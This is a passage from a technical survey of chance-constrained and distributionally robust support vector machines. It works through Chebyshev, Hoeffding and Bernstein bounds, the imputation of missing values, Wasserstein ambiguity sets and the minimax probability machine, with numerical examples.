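Shivaswamy and colleagues start from the multivariate form of the inequality, which applies to any half-space that does not contain the mean. Over all distributions with mean x̄ and covariance Σ, the largest possible probability of the half-space is 1/(1 + d²), where d² is the smallest value of (x − x̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄) in it. For the half-space of inputs that violate the margin constraint, d equals dᵢ, so this form gives the same γ.

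A smaller γ would not be enough, because some distribution reaches the bound. Let X equal ε with probability σ²/(σ² + ε²), and −σ²/ε otherwise. Then X has mean 0 and variance σ², and it reaches ε exactly as often as the inequality allows. We can construct a corresponding distribution of inputs by moving x along Σᵢw so that the score follows this two-point pattern, then adding independent variation parallel to the boundary to make the covariance Σᵢ. The added variation does not affect the score.

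In the example, the probability that the sample is on the wrong side could be as high as 21%, compared with 2.7% for normal errors. It reaches 21% when the score is 3.80 with probability 79% and 0, right on the boundary, with probability 21%. An instrument might produce this pattern if it usually read slightly low but read far too high about one time in five. Few instruments behave like that, and the extreme distribution also depends on w, so the constraint guards against a fault that happens to match the classifier. The main objection to the distribution-free version is that it makes the constraint stricter to protect against errors that nobody expects. Its advantage is that it needs no assumption about the tails.

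The result is not specific to classification. *Chance-constrained optimization under limited distributional information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2022) credits it to El Ghaoui and colleagues and reports that Calafiore and El Ghaoui, as well as Wagner, also discovered it.

### The price of dropping normality

The normal and distribution-free constraints differ only in γ.

| Error tolerance η | γ, normal errors | γ, any distribution |
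|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.84 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.28 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 4.36 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 31.61 |

At η = 0.10, the distribution-free ellipsoid is 2.3 times as large as the normal one in every direction, and at η = 0.01 it is 4.3 times as large. For small tolerances, dividing η by 10 roughly triples the distribution-free γ, whereas the normal γ grows slowly because normal tails are thin. A very small tolerance is therefore practical only under normality, and the answer then depends most on the tails, which are the hardest part of the distribution to check.

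The two laboratory samples, recorded at (2, 1) and (0, 0), show what this does to a trained boundary. Suppose the first feature has an error with standard deviation 0.5 and the second is exact. Each constraint loses 0.5γ|w₁|. Without slack, and with w₁ ≥ 0, adding the two constraints gives

(2 − γ)w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2.

If γ is below 2, the shortest solution is proportional to (2 − γ, 1). Under normality with η = 0.05, it is w = (0.63, 1.78), so the first feature gets about a third of the weight of the second. Once γ reaches 2, the first feature no longer helps and the solution is w = (0, 2), with the boundary at x₂ = 0.5. Under normality, this happens only when η is below 2.3%. In the distribution-free version, it happens whenever η is at most 20%, so at any of the usual tolerances that version discards a feature on which the two records differ by four standard deviations.

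The larger multiplier controls the average score in the bad cases as well as their frequency. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe a result of Zymler and colleagues for a single linear constraint and an ambiguity set with a fixed mean and covariance. In this setting, the distribution-free chance constraint is equivalent to a seemingly stricter condition. With η = 0.05, this condition requires the average signed score over the worst 5% of outcomes to be at least 1 − ξᵢ. The normal constraint does not ensure this, because the worst 5% of a normal distribution lies on average 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, and the constraint allows for only 1.64.

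Other assumptions are possible between normality and none at all. Wang and Pardalos note that Bernstein bounds, which use limits on the errors as well as moments, can be less conservative but require independence. *Robust chance-constrained support vector machines with second-order moment information*, a later paper by Wang, Fan and Pardalos, uses only the mean and covariance.

### Tolerances above one half

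If η is greater than 0.5, Φ⁻¹(1 − η) is negative and the normal constraint becomes

yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) + |γ|√(wᵀΣᵢw) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

More variance now makes the constraint easier to satisfy, and the set of solutions is no longer convex, as with Bi and Zhang's favourable constraint. For a point of class +1 with a single feature of mean 0 and variance 1, and with b = 0, ξ = 0 and η = 0.7, the constraint is satisfied through the upper tail of the distribution when w ≥ 1.91 and through the lower tail when w ≤ −1.91, but not for any value in between.

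At η = 0.5, γ is zero and the normal version reduces to an ordinary SVM trained on the means. Bhattacharyya and colleagues doubted that anyone would want a larger tolerance, since uncertain data ought to make a constraint stricter.

The distribution-free version stays convex for every η between 0 and 1 because its multiplier is never negative. Even at η = 0.5, it requires the mean to clear the threshold by one standard deviation. A skewed distribution can have most of its probability below its mean, so a mean on the right side of the threshold does not guarantee that most outcomes are there too. Recovering the ordinary SVM from this version requires setting γ = 0 directly.

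### Misprints in the 2006 paper

Because κ has the two conflicting meanings noted earlier, anyone who implements the method from Shivaswamy and colleagues' paper should derive γ independently, as above. In the normal version, entering κ = 0.05 for a required probability of 95% gives a multiplier of −1.64, and a convex solver will usually reject the problem. The same mistake is more dangerous in the distribution-free version, where the multiplier is too small but still positive, so the solver reports no error and returns a classifier with almost no protection.

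The proof also omits a square, giving the expression for d² as the expression for d. Taken literally, this would give a multiplier of 19 at a tolerance of 5%, instead of √19 ≈ 4.36. The 2004 paper by Bhattacharyya and colleagues also has κ where it should have 1 − κ in one intermediate line, but its final formula is correct.

Both multipliers derived here agree with those in *Ambiguous Chance-Constrained Binary Programs under Mean-Covariance Information* (Zhang, Jiang and Shen, 2016), which uses a single symbol for the probability of violation. That paper studies yes-or-no decisions, such as assigning surgeries to operating rooms that should rarely run late. A quick test for any implementation is to lower the tolerance and check whether γ rises.

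### What a tolerance of 5% covers

The constraint guarantees that the classifier is right about the true input with a probability of at least 1 − η only if the slack ξᵢ is below 1, which makes the threshold 1 − ξᵢ positive. In the example with w = (3, 4), the distribution-free constraint at η = 0.05 subtracts 4.36 × 1.55 from a mean of 3, and the slack is 4.77. The constraint then guarantees only that the score is at least −3.77 with a probability of at least 95%. To find how many training points are guaranteed to be classified correctly with probability 1 − η or more, a user can count those with a slack below 1.

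The probability also applies to each point separately. If 100 records have independent errors and each violates its constraint with a probability of exactly 5%, the chance that none of them does is 0.6%. By the Bonferroni inequality, the probability of at least one violation is no more than the sum of the individual probabilities, so a tolerance of 0.0005 for each record is enough for all 100 constraints to hold together with a probability of at least 95%. The multiplier then rises to 3.29 under normality and to 44.7 without it, which makes the distribution-free version hardly usable. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe the equal division of the tolerance as conservative, but optimizing the division is difficult in general.

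Separate constraints are usually adequate for training a classifier, because the aim is a good boundary, which doesn't require every training point to be correct at the same time. The joint probability that all points are correct becomes relevant when each point represents a particular patient or machine whose status matters.

### Records with missing values

This method works well for incomplete records because the available data provide the mean and covariance of the missing values. Both papers use essentially the same procedure.

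Training starts with an estimate of the mean μ and covariance Σ of each class. When values are missing, the expectation maximization (EM) algorithm can estimate μ and Σ. It starts with a guess at both, uses it to estimate the missing entries from the observed ones, recomputes μ and Σ, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

The papers describe only briefly how EM recomputes Σ, and this step is easy to get wrong. An imputed value lies exactly where the observed features predict, without the scatter of a real value, so EM has to add back the variance of the missing entries. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, the second feature has a variance of 0.64 once the first is known. If half the records lack the second feature and the program treats the imputed values as real data, it will estimate this variance as 0.32. A normal chance constraint with a nominal probability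 of 95% may then hold with a probability of only 88%.

The next step is to fill in each training record, using the moments of its own class. Split the features into an observed part a and a missing part m, and split μ and Σ in the same way. The imputed values are

μₘ + ΣₘₐΣₐₐ⁻¹(xₐ − μₐ),

where Σₐₐ contains the covariances among the observed features and Σₘₐ those between missing and observed ones. The remaining uncertainty is the conditional covariance

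C = Σₘₘ − ΣₘₐΣₐₐ⁻¹Σₐₘ.

The record's matrix Σᵢ has C in the rows and columns of the missing features and zeros elsewhere, because the observed features are exact.

Complete records keep the ordinary margin constraint in training, and each incomplete record gets the cone constraint. Since Σᵢ is zero on the observed features, the extra term is γ√(wₘᵀCwₘ), which involves only the weights on the features that this record lacks. If the earlier record, with 2 measured and 1.2 imputed, belongs to class +1, its constraint with η = 0.05 and normal errors is

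2w₁ + 1.2w₂ + b ≥ 1 − ξ + 1.32|w₂|.

Each unit of positive weight on the second feature adds 1.2 to the left side and 1.32 to the right, so the imputed value does not help this record. If the correlation were 0.9, the imputed value would be 1.8 and the safety term only 0.72|w₂|, so the second feature would help. The method therefore gives an imputed value more influence the better the observed features predict it.

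A new record that is incomplete presents an additional difficulty, because its class is unknown and the imputation depends on the class. Shivaswamy and colleagues fill it in twice, once with the moments of each class. For each version they divide the score by its standard deviation,

d₊ = (w·x₊ + b)/√(wᵀΣ₊w) and d₋ = (w·x₋ + b)/√(wᵀΣ₋w),

where x₊ and x₋ are the two completed records and Σ₊ and Σ₋ their covariance matrices. They keep the version with the larger absolute value and output the sign of its score.

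Suppose class +1 has mean (0, 0) and class −1 has mean (0, −2), both with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The classifier has w = (−0.5, 1) and b = 1, and the new record has a value of 2 for the first feature and is missing the second. Under class +1 the completed record is (2, 1.2), with a score of 1.2. Under class −1 it is (2, −0.8), with a score of −0.8. The score has a standard deviation of 0.8 under both classes, so the ratios of score to standard deviation are d₊ = 1.5 and d₋ = −1. The rule keeps the class +1 version and predicts +1. If the classifier puts no weight on the missing features, the standard deviations are zero and the ratios are undefined, but both versions have the same score, and its sign gives the prediction.

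This rule chooses the more confident prediction, which is not always the more probable one. Unlike a full probability model, it ignores how common each class is and how typical the observed values are of each class. In the example, the first feature has the same distribution in both classes, so the observed value 2 does not by itself favor either class. If class −1 were nine times as common as the other class, it would therefore be the better guess.

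### When the moments are estimates

Even the distribution-free version relies on assumptions when missing values are imputed. If the features are normal, the formulas for the imputed values and for C give the exact conditional mean and covariance. For other distributions, they give the best linear prediction and its average squared error, though the actual uncertainty may vary from record to record. Shivaswamy and colleagues point out that any method that supplies a mean and a covariance can replace the linear model. But the 95% probability holds for a particular record only if the mean and covariance are right for that record. Both can be wrong if the reason a value is missing depends on the value itself, such as when a clinic skips a blood test for patients who look healthy.

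Zhang and colleagues show how to enlarge the multiplier when the moments themselves are uncertain. Suppose that, in every direction, the true mean is within p standard deviations of the estimate, and the average squared deviation from the estimated mean is at most q times the estimated variance. If p²/q is no greater than η, the multiplier becomes

γ = p + √((q − p²)(1 − η)/η),

and otherwise it is √(q/η). With p = 0.2, q = 1.2 and η = 0.05, it rises from 4.36 to 4.89. The constraint keeps its form, so the training problem is no harder to solve. To choose p and q, they suggest splitting the data in half, estimating the moments on each half, and making the allowance large enough for the estimates from one half to cover those from the other. This allows for sampling error, but if values are missing for a reason that biases both halves alike, the comparison will not reveal it.

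## Tighter and broader probability guarantees

The distribution-free constraint of Shivaswamy and colleagues uses only a mean and a covariance, so it has to allow for errors of any size. But many features have limits. For example, a percentage lies between 0 and 100, and an instrument that rounds to the nearest unit is never off by more than half a unit. If the errors in different features are also independent, these limits justify a much smaller safety allowance than Chebyshev's inequality gives.

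### Independent errors within known ranges

Suppose we know the mean of each feature of a record, and feature j always stays within sⱼ of its mean. Let S be the amount by which the errors lower the signed score. Feature j contributes at most sⱼ|wⱼ| to S. S reaches its maximum only if every error takes its worst value at once, which is very unlikely when there are many independent errors.

Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. For any t > 0, applying Markov's inequality to exp(tS) gives

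Pr{S ≥ d} ≤ exp(−td) · E[exp(tS)].

Independence turns E[exp(tS)] into a product with one factor per feature. Over a feature's range, the exponential curve lies below the straight line that joins its two ends, so the factor for feature j is at most cosh(tsⱼ|wⱼ|), which is at most exp(t²sⱼ²wⱼ²/2). If V is the sum of all the sⱼ²wⱼ², the bound becomes exp(−td + t²V/2). It is smallest at t = d/V, where it equals exp(−d²/2V). Setting this equal to η and solving for d gives the training constraint

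y(w·x̄ + b) ≥ 1 − ξ + √(2 ln(1/η)) · √(Σⱼ sⱼ²wⱼ²).

This is again a second-order cone constraint. The Hoeffding multiplier is 2.45 at a tolerance of 5% and only 3.72 at 0.1%, where the Chebyshev multiplier is 31.6. But Hoeffding's multiplier applies to half-widths, while Chebyshev's applies to standard deviations. At a tolerance of 5%, Hoeffding's allowance is smaller if each half-width is less than 1.78 standard deviations.

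The table compares the allowances for 100 independent features, each with weight 1 and half-width 1, at η = 0.05. Each error has variance 1 if it is always +1 or −1, the largest variance possible, and 1/3 if it is uniform. The formulas in the last three rows come up again below.

| Bound | Information used | Allowance, variance 1 | Allowance, variance 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full box | Ranges | 100 | 100 |
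| Chebyshev | Means, variances, covariances | 43.6 | 25.2 |
| Hoeffding | Means, ranges, independence | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Bernstein's inequality | The same and variances | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Refined Bennett | The same and variances | 24.4 | 14.7 |
| Normal approximation | Means, variances, normality of the score | 16.4 | 9.5 |

These differences can determine whether a usable classifier exists. Suppose one sample of class +1 has a recorded value of 0.3 in all 100 features, and one sample of class −1 has −0.3 in all 100. By symmetry, the best weights all equal some c, with b = 0, and each signed score is 30c. The box subtracts 100c from each score, and Chebyshev's inequality, with variances of 1, subtracts 43.6c. In both cases any positive c makes the constraints harder to satisfy, so the solution is w = 0. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 24.5c, so c = 0.18 satisfies the constraints. The margin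 is then 1.1, compared with 6 for an ordinary SVM.

The box constraint needs a smaller allowance when there are few features. For a single feature, the largest possible drop is s|w|, but Hoeffding's allowance is 2.45s|w|. With equal weights and half-widths, Hoeffding's allowance is smaller than the box's only when there are six or more features. For a fixed ‖w‖₁, Hoeffding's allowance also falls as the weight spreads over more features, so it favours classifiers that use many features, while the box constraint tends to favour those that use few.

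The box and Hoeffding allowances can be combined. If the weights are split as w = u + v, the box allowance for u plus Hoeffding's allowance for v is a valid total, because the error from u never exceeds the first and the error from v exceeds the second with probability at most η. The solver can choose the split during training, and the problem remains an SOCP. If a feature with weight 1 and half-width 20 is added to the 100 features above, the box allowance is 120 and Hoeffding's is 54.7. Using the box allowance for the wide feature and Hoeffding's for the rest gives 20 + 24.5 = 44.5.

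Limits on a feature's values can also improve an uncertainty set that doesn't use probabilities. If a concentration of 0.3 may be off by 0.5, a symmetric interval includes −0.2, which is impossible. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) proposes a set for positive-valued data and applies it to an SVM trained on measurements of wines. The experiment left out the usual penalty on w, but the robust constraints had a similar effect to that penalty. This agrees with the earlier finding that robust training with uncertainty sets of the same size is largely a form of regularization.

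### Bernstein relaxations

Bhadra, Saketha Nath and colleagues brought such bounds to SVMs with interval data in *Interval Data Classification under Partial Information* (2009). Ben-Tal, Bhadra and colleagues developed the approach further in *Chance constrained uncertain classification via robust optimization* (2010). They call it a Bernstein bounding scheme, after the general method of bounding E[exp(tS)]. The formula usually called Bernstein's inequality is one result of this method.

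Hoeffding's inequality ignores where the mean lies within the range. A feature that lies between 0 and 10 and has a mean of 1 cannot often be near 10. For this range and mean, the mean of exp(tx) is largest when x is 10 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. For the cone constraint, we need a number s such that exp(t + t²s²/2) is at least as large as this maximum for every t. Hoeffding's inequality uses half the range, s = 5, but the smallest value that works is 4.27. For 100 such features with weight 1, the smaller value reduces the allowance from 122 to 104. If we know a feature's mean only to within mⱼ, subtracting a further mⱼ|wⱼ| covers the worst case.

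The quadratic exponent keeps the problem an SOCP, because minimizing over t then leaves a Euclidean norm, but it also loosens the bound. The feature in the example has a standard deviation of at most 3, so an allowance based on 4.27 is still cautious. Jacquet and Zorgati (2022) explain in *Tight Bound for Sum of Heterogeneous Random Variables* that Ben-Tal and colleagues start from a sharp bound on E[exp(tS)], which uses each feature's range, mean and variance, and then loosen it to obtain cone constraints.

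Jacquet and Zorgati keep the sharp bound, which they call a refined Bennett inequality. It is as tight as possible for a single variable with a given mean, variance and largest deviation, because a two-point distribution attains it. For a sum, the best t generally has no closed formula, so the solver has to find t and w together. Substituting z = 1/t makes the constraint convex, but it contains exponentials and logarithms and is no longer a second-order cone constraint. In random tests, their bound was always better than Hoeffding's and Bennett's. Chebyshev's one-sided inequality was better than theirs only when the probability in question was large, typically above 20%.

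The clearest figures in their paper come from a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable items while keeping their uncertain total weight within a limit. They allowed a 3% chance of exceeding the limit and let each weight vary by up to five standard deviations. In one instance with 10,000 items, using the refined bound reduced the value of the solution by 0.30%. The loss was 0.33% with Bernstein's inequality, 0.58% with Chebyshev's and 1.33% with Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's inequality did worst because the ranges were wide compared with the standard deviations. If the weights had been known to be normally distributed, the loss would have been 0.19%.

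For SVMs, Jacquet and Zorgati report that their constraint improves on the boundary from Ben-Tal and colleagues' method and remains practical for sizeable problems. Ben-Tal and colleagues report wider margins than Chebyshev-based classifiers, and better results than earlier methods in many of their experiments on synthetic and real data. The wider margins are weak evidence of better predictions, because a smaller allowance widens the margin by construction.

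### When the errors move together

The method requires the errors in different features to be independent, as Wang and Pardalos noted, although Bhadra and colleagues write in their abstract that it assumes nothing about the uncertainty beyond its support (the range of possible values) and mean. In a counterexample, all 100 features in the example share one error, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature still has mean error zero and half-width 1, but the score now drops by 100 half the time. At any tolerance below one half, no allowance smaller than the full box is valid.

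Shared errors are common. A scanner that is set too bright shifts every pixel, and one badly prepared tissue sample can affect thousands of gene measurements. For the two samples at ±0.3, Hoeffding's inequality gave a classifier with a stated tolerance of 5%. If a calibration fault shifts all the features by the same amount, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, that classifier misclassifies each sample's true value with probability 35%.

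Chebyshev's inequality remains valid when errors are correlated, provided the covariance matrix includes the correlations, but the allowance it requires grows quickly. With variances of 1 and a correlation of ρ between every pair of features, the variance of the score is 100 + 9,900ρ. A correlation of 0.01 raises the allowance from 43.6 to 61.5. Above 0.043, the allowance exceeds 100, the largest drop that can occur, and with fully shared errors it reaches 436. Once the allowance exceeds 100, the box is the least conservative valid choice, even though it assumes nothing about probability.

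If the errors are independent between groups of features but not within them, Hoeffding's inequality still applies with each group treated as one variable. Ten groups of ten features, with one error shared by all the features in a group, give ten variables of half-width 10 and an allowance of 77.4. A user who is unsure about independence could compute the allowance for several plausible groupings before relying on the smallest allowance.

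### Sampling when there is no formula

Constraint sampling, which imposes an ordinary margin constraint at random draws from each uncertain point, needs neither a convenient shape nor independence. By Calafiore and Campi's bound, the sufficient number of draws for a convex problem with n variables is

(2n/η) ln(2/η) + (2/η) ln(1/β) + 2n,

where η is the allowed probability that a new draw violates the constraint, and β is the probability that the sample is so unrepresentative that this limit fails. For n = 10, η = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the three terms are about 1,476, 184 and 20, so 1,680 draws are enough.

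Greater confidence requires few extra draws because β appears only inside a logarithm. To be 99% sure that the limit holds for all of 100 uncertain points, we can divide β equally among them, which raises the number of draws per point from 1,680 to 1,864. Lowering the violation probability η to 0.5% has a much larger effect, raising the count to about 25,800 per point.

Most of the draws are needed because the solver chooses the classifier after seeing them. Checking a finished classifier takes far fewer draws. If 90 fresh draws from one point's distribution all satisfy its constraint, the violation probability is below 5% with 99% confidence, because 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01. In both cases the probability refers to the distribution that generated the draws. If a user samples rotations of a digit uniformly between −10 and 10 degrees, the guarantee covers at least 95% of those angles. The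 remaining 5% could all lie near 10 degrees, and an input always rotated that far could violate the constraint every time.

Some of the sampled constraints can also be allowed to fail. *Chance constrained conic-segmentation support vector machine with uncertain data* (Peng, Canessa and Allen-Zhao, 2021) treats the training records in each class as draws from that class's distribution and requires at least a fraction 1 − η of the records in each class to satisfy the margin constraint. The solver chooses which records to ignore. With 200 records in a class and η = 0.05, it can ignore up to ten, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten. The training problem therefore has a yes-or-no variable for every record, which makes it a mixed-integer program, and these are generally much harder to solve than an SOCP.

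Ignoring a record completely helps when some labels are wrong, which the methods described so far assume never happens. A soft-margin SVM assigns more slack to a mislabelled record the further it lies on the wrong side, so one such record can move the boundary a long way. In the mixed-integer version, a record has no influence once the solver ignores it. The method of Peng and colleagues also handles more than two classes. Its solution approaches that of the true chance-constrained problem as the number of records grows, but a finite sample gives no safety margin. A boundary that fails on exactly 5% of the training records will often fail on more than 5% of new ones, because the solver fitted it to the training records.

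### A guarantee for all points at once

Dividing a 5% tolerance equally among 100 records, as in the earlier calculation, raises the Chebyshev multiplier to 44.7. In the example with 100 independent features of variance 1, the allowance would then be 447, so the box would be far better.

Hoeffding's multiplier rises only from 2.45 to 3.90, and its allowance from 24.5 to 39.0, so a joint guarantee is practical when the features have limited ranges and independent errors. Dividing the tolerance equally among the records makes the guarantee little stricter than necessary. If the records are independent, the exact per-record tolerance is 0.0513% instead of 0.05%, which lowers the Chebyshev multiplier only to 44.1. If they are dependent, the violations may be mutually exclusive, in which case their probabilities add up and the Bonferroni bound is exact.

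This calculation assumes independence between records, which is separate from the independence between features that Hoeffding's inequality requires. Samples processed on the same day may not be independent of each other, even if the errors in each sample's features are independent.

*Globalized distributionally robust chance-constrained support vector machine based on core sets* (Li, Bao and Xing, 2025) lists a joint chance-constrained SVM by Khanjani-Shiraz and colleagues among the methods that use Chebyshev's inequality to obtain an SOCP. Such a method does not assume that features are independent. But its multiplier grows roughly with the square root of the number of records, so it is better suited to cases where a few uncertain records matter together than to routine training on thousands.

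### Distributions close to the data

An ambiguity set with a fixed mean and covariance includes distributions very unlike the data, such as the two-point distribution that makes Chebyshev's inequality exact. One alternative is to include only distributions close to the observed one. The Wasserstein distance measures closeness as the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the most efficient way to do this moves 10% of the probability by 0.2, the distance is 0.02. A Wasserstein ball of radius θ contains every distribution within distance θ of a central one, usually the distribution that gives equal probability to each of N observed points.

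*Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) reviews two general results for balls of this kind. The chance constraint has an equivalent deterministic form, and some worst-case distribution has at most N + 1 points. Suppose, for example, that we have N = 100 observations of one class and want at most 5% of that class to violate the margin constraint. In the worst case for a given classifier, the observations nearest to the violating region move first, because they have the shortest distance to go.

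If θ = 0.02, the total distance available for moving the 100 observations is 2. Suppose the nearest observations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 from the violating region. Moving the first five into it uses 1.5, and the remaining 0.5 can move five sixths of the sixth observation's probability. The worst-case violation probability is 5.8%, so the constraint fails. Because the sixth observation is split between two locations, the worst-case distribution has one more point than the data.

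In general, the constraint holds if the fraction η of observations nearest the violating region are on average at least θ/η away from it. Here θ/η is 0.4, twenty times the radius θ. A small radius can therefore require a large margin when η is small. The constraint does not assume that features are independent, because whole observations are shifted rather than individual features.

Training is hard because which observations are nearest depends on w. According to Li and colleagues, Ma and Wang turned a chance-constrained SVM with a Wasserstein ambiguity set into an SOCP in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Other researchers bound the worst average slack instead of the probability of a violation. Moving a point by one unit changes its slack by at most the dual norm of w, so the worst average over the ball is at most the average slack on the data plus θ times that norm. Minimizing this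 bound is a convex problem, equivalent to training an ordinary SVM with a penalty on the dual norm.

A Wasserstein ball can also be centred on a smooth distribution instead of the observations themselves. *Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization using a Continuous Parameter Space Wasserstein-2 Ambiguity Set* (2026) uses mixtures of normal distributions, which can approximate any distribution if they have enough components. Its ambiguity set allows for errors in fitting the mixture, which matter most when there are few data. The method is for linear chance constraints in general, and an SVM's margin constraint has this form. The method might therefore suit classes with several distinct clusters, but this would need testing.

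### One constraint for each class

When every record has its own chance constraint, training slows as the data set grows. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) addresses this slowdown for worst-case SVMs in which every record has its own Euclidean ball. Its screening rules identify records that provably cannot affect the solution, so the solver can drop them. Li and colleagues describe how Huang and colleagues instead grouped similar records and gave each group a single chance constraint.

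Li and colleagues use only two constraints, one per class. Each requires a random member of the class to satisfy y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξ with probability at least 1 − η under every distribution in an ambiguity set. Li and colleagues assume that the records of each class are independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, the guarantee covers new members of the class as well as the true values behind existing records.

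Their ambiguity set has three conditions. The first two allow for sampling error by requiring the mean to lie within an ellipsoid around the sample mean and letting the average squared deviation from the sample mean exceed the sample covariance by at most a given factor. The third limits the average distance from members of the class to a core set, an ellipsoid that the user places towards the other class, near where the boundary should be. The resulting training problem is a semidefinite program whose size depends on the number of features but not the number of records.

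The method includes the core set because the first two conditions alone are too cautious. In one simulation, the two classes were normal with means (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and a variance of 1 in every direction. A boundary halfway between the means is 1.41 standard deviations from each. At η = 0.05, Chebyshev's inequality requires at least 4.36 standard deviations, so the best solution is w = 0 with a slack of 1 for each class. Li and colleagues obtained weights of almost zero when they removed the core-set condition.

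Switching the condition on produced useful boundaries but undermined the guarantee, a problem they do not discuss. In that simulation they sized the core sets to hold about a tenth of the training data and set the condition's weight to 400, which limits the average distance from the core set to 1/400, or 0.0025. For a class of this shape, the average distance from an ellipse around the mean that holds a tenth of the class is about 0.8. The true distribution is therefore far outside the ambiguity set, and the 5% tolerance does not bound the error on actual members of the class. No line could have achieved 5% error on both classes anyway, since the best possible error rate is 7.9%. In this experiment, the core set is better understood as a way of tuning the boundary.

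As a classifier, the model did well in their tests, each repeated 20 times with 20% of the data used for training.

| Data set | Features | Ordinary SVM, accuracy | One constraint per record | One constraint per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 9 | 94.2% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| Balance-scale | 4 | 94.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 83.2% | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Cod-RNA | 8 | 92.9% | – | 93.5% |

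The gains over the ordinary SVM are 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues chose the position and size of the core sets case by case but fixed C at 16 for every method, so some of the advantage may come from extra tuning. Simulations with normal classes of equal spread also favour a method that works from class means. With 10 features, the new model was 92.2% accurate, close to the best possible 92.1% for those distributions, while the ordinary SVM was 90.5% accurate. A rule that assigns each input to the nearest class mean would have been a useful comparison, since it might have done as well.

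The time savings are easier to attribute to the model. In a simulation with 30 features, increasing the training set from 120 to 480 records raised the training time of the per-record method from 3.4 to 17.4 seconds, while the per-class model took 4 to 6 seconds throughout. On Cod-RNA, which has almost 60,000 records, the per-class model took 0.9 seconds, compared with 23.9 for a standard SVM program. Its training time rises with the number of features, from 1 second with 10 features to 32 seconds with 50. Li and colleagues therefore tried keeping only the directions in which each class varies most. With half the directions on the Ionosphere data, training took 1 second instead of 8, and accuracy rose slightly to 85.3%.

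## Bounding the error rate from class means and covariances

With one constraint per class, a chosen tolerance can be impossible to meet, as 5% was for the two normal classes in Li and colleagues' simulation. The minimax probability machine (MPM) avoids this problem because the user does not choose a tolerance. Training finds the linear boundary with the highest accuracy that can be guaranteed in both classes, and returns both the boundary and that accuracy, α. For those two classes, it would return the line halfway between the means, with α = 66.7%.

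In *Minimax Probability Machine* (2001), Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues presented the MPM as an alternative to two existing approaches. The first models each class with a specific distribution, usually the normal, and calculates error rates that are only as good as the model. The second, used by the SVM, does not model the classes, and its training problem gives no error rate. The MPM uses the mean and covariance matrix of each class and allows every distribution that has them. Because the uncertainty is about a whole class instead of one record, the bound on the error rate covers new inputs.

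### Deriving the cone program

Let class +1 have mean x̄₊ and covariance Σ₊, and class −1 mean x̄₋ and covariance Σ₋. The MPM chooses w, b and α to

maximize α

subject to Pr{w·x + b ≥ 0} ≥ α for every distribution of class +1 with mean x̄₊ and covariance Σ₊,

and Pr{w·x + b ≤ 0} ≥ α for every distribution of class −1 with mean x̄₋ and covariance Σ₋.

Because α applies to each class separately, the overall error rate is at most 1 − α whatever the proportions of the two classes.

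Write s₊ = √(wᵀΣ₊w) and s₋ = √(wᵀΣ₋w) for the standard deviations of the score. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, for which Honorio Carrillo and Jaakkola (2018), in *Tight bounds for the expected risk of linear classifiers*, give a simpler proof, the two constraints are equivalent to

w·x̄₊ + b ≥ γs₊ and −(w·x̄₋ + b) ≥ γs₋, with γ = √(α/(1 − α)).

This is the earlier distribution-free multiplier with 1 − α in place of η, called κ in the MPM papers. The mean scores must exceed 0 instead of 1 − ξ because the MPM has no margin or slacks.

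Since γ increases with α, we can maximize γ instead. The constraints confine b to an interval:

γs₊ − w·x̄₊ ≤ b ≤ −w·x̄₋ − γs₋.

A suitable b exists if the left end is no larger than the right end, which gives a condition without b:

w·(x̄₊ − x̄₋) ≥ γ(s₊ + s₋).

Doubling w doubles both sides, so the length of w is arbitrary, and we can fix it by setting w·(x̄₊ − x̄₋) = 1. This is possible whenever the means differ. The largest γ for a given w is then 1/(s₊ + s₋), and the training problem becomes

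minimize √(wᵀΣ₊w) + √(wᵀΣ₋w) subject to w·(x̄₊ − x̄₋) = 1.

This is again an SOCP. At the solution the interval for b shrinks to a single point, so b = γs₊ − w·x̄₊. The bound on the error rate is

1 − α = 1/(1 + γ²).

Lanckriet and colleagues solved the problem with repeated least squares. A standard deviation s is the smallest value of (d + s²/d)/2 over positive d, so the objective is quadratic in w if we fix a value of d for each class. The algorithm minimizes this quadratic, resets each d to the current standard deviation, and repeats. Neither step can increase the objective, and the process converges to the global minimum. With N records and n features, computing the moments takes time proportional to Nn² and the optimization takes time proportional to n³, so the number of records has little effect once the moments are known.

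Fisher's discriminant analysis, a much older method, minimizes the sum of the two variances, wᵀΣ₊w + wᵀΣ₋w, under the same constraint. El Ghaoui points out that Fisher's method has no clear way to set b and no clear probabilistic interpretation, while the MPM provides both with a similar amount of computation. If one covariance matrix is a multiple of the other, the two methods choose the same direction for w.

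### An example with one feature

Suppose class +1 has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and class −1 has mean −3 and standard deviation 2. The normalization requires 6w = 1, so w = 1/6. The scores have standard deviations of 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1/2, so γ = 2. Then b = 2/6 − 3/6 = −1/6, and the boundary is at x = 1, two standard deviations from each mean. The worst-case error is 1/(1 + 4) = 20%, so the guaranteed accuracy is 80%.

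A threshold at 0, halfway between the means, would be three standard deviations from the mean of class +1 but only 1.5 from the mean of class −1, so the worst-case errors would be 10% and 30.8%. The MPM moves the threshold towards class +1, the less variable class, until the two errors are equal.

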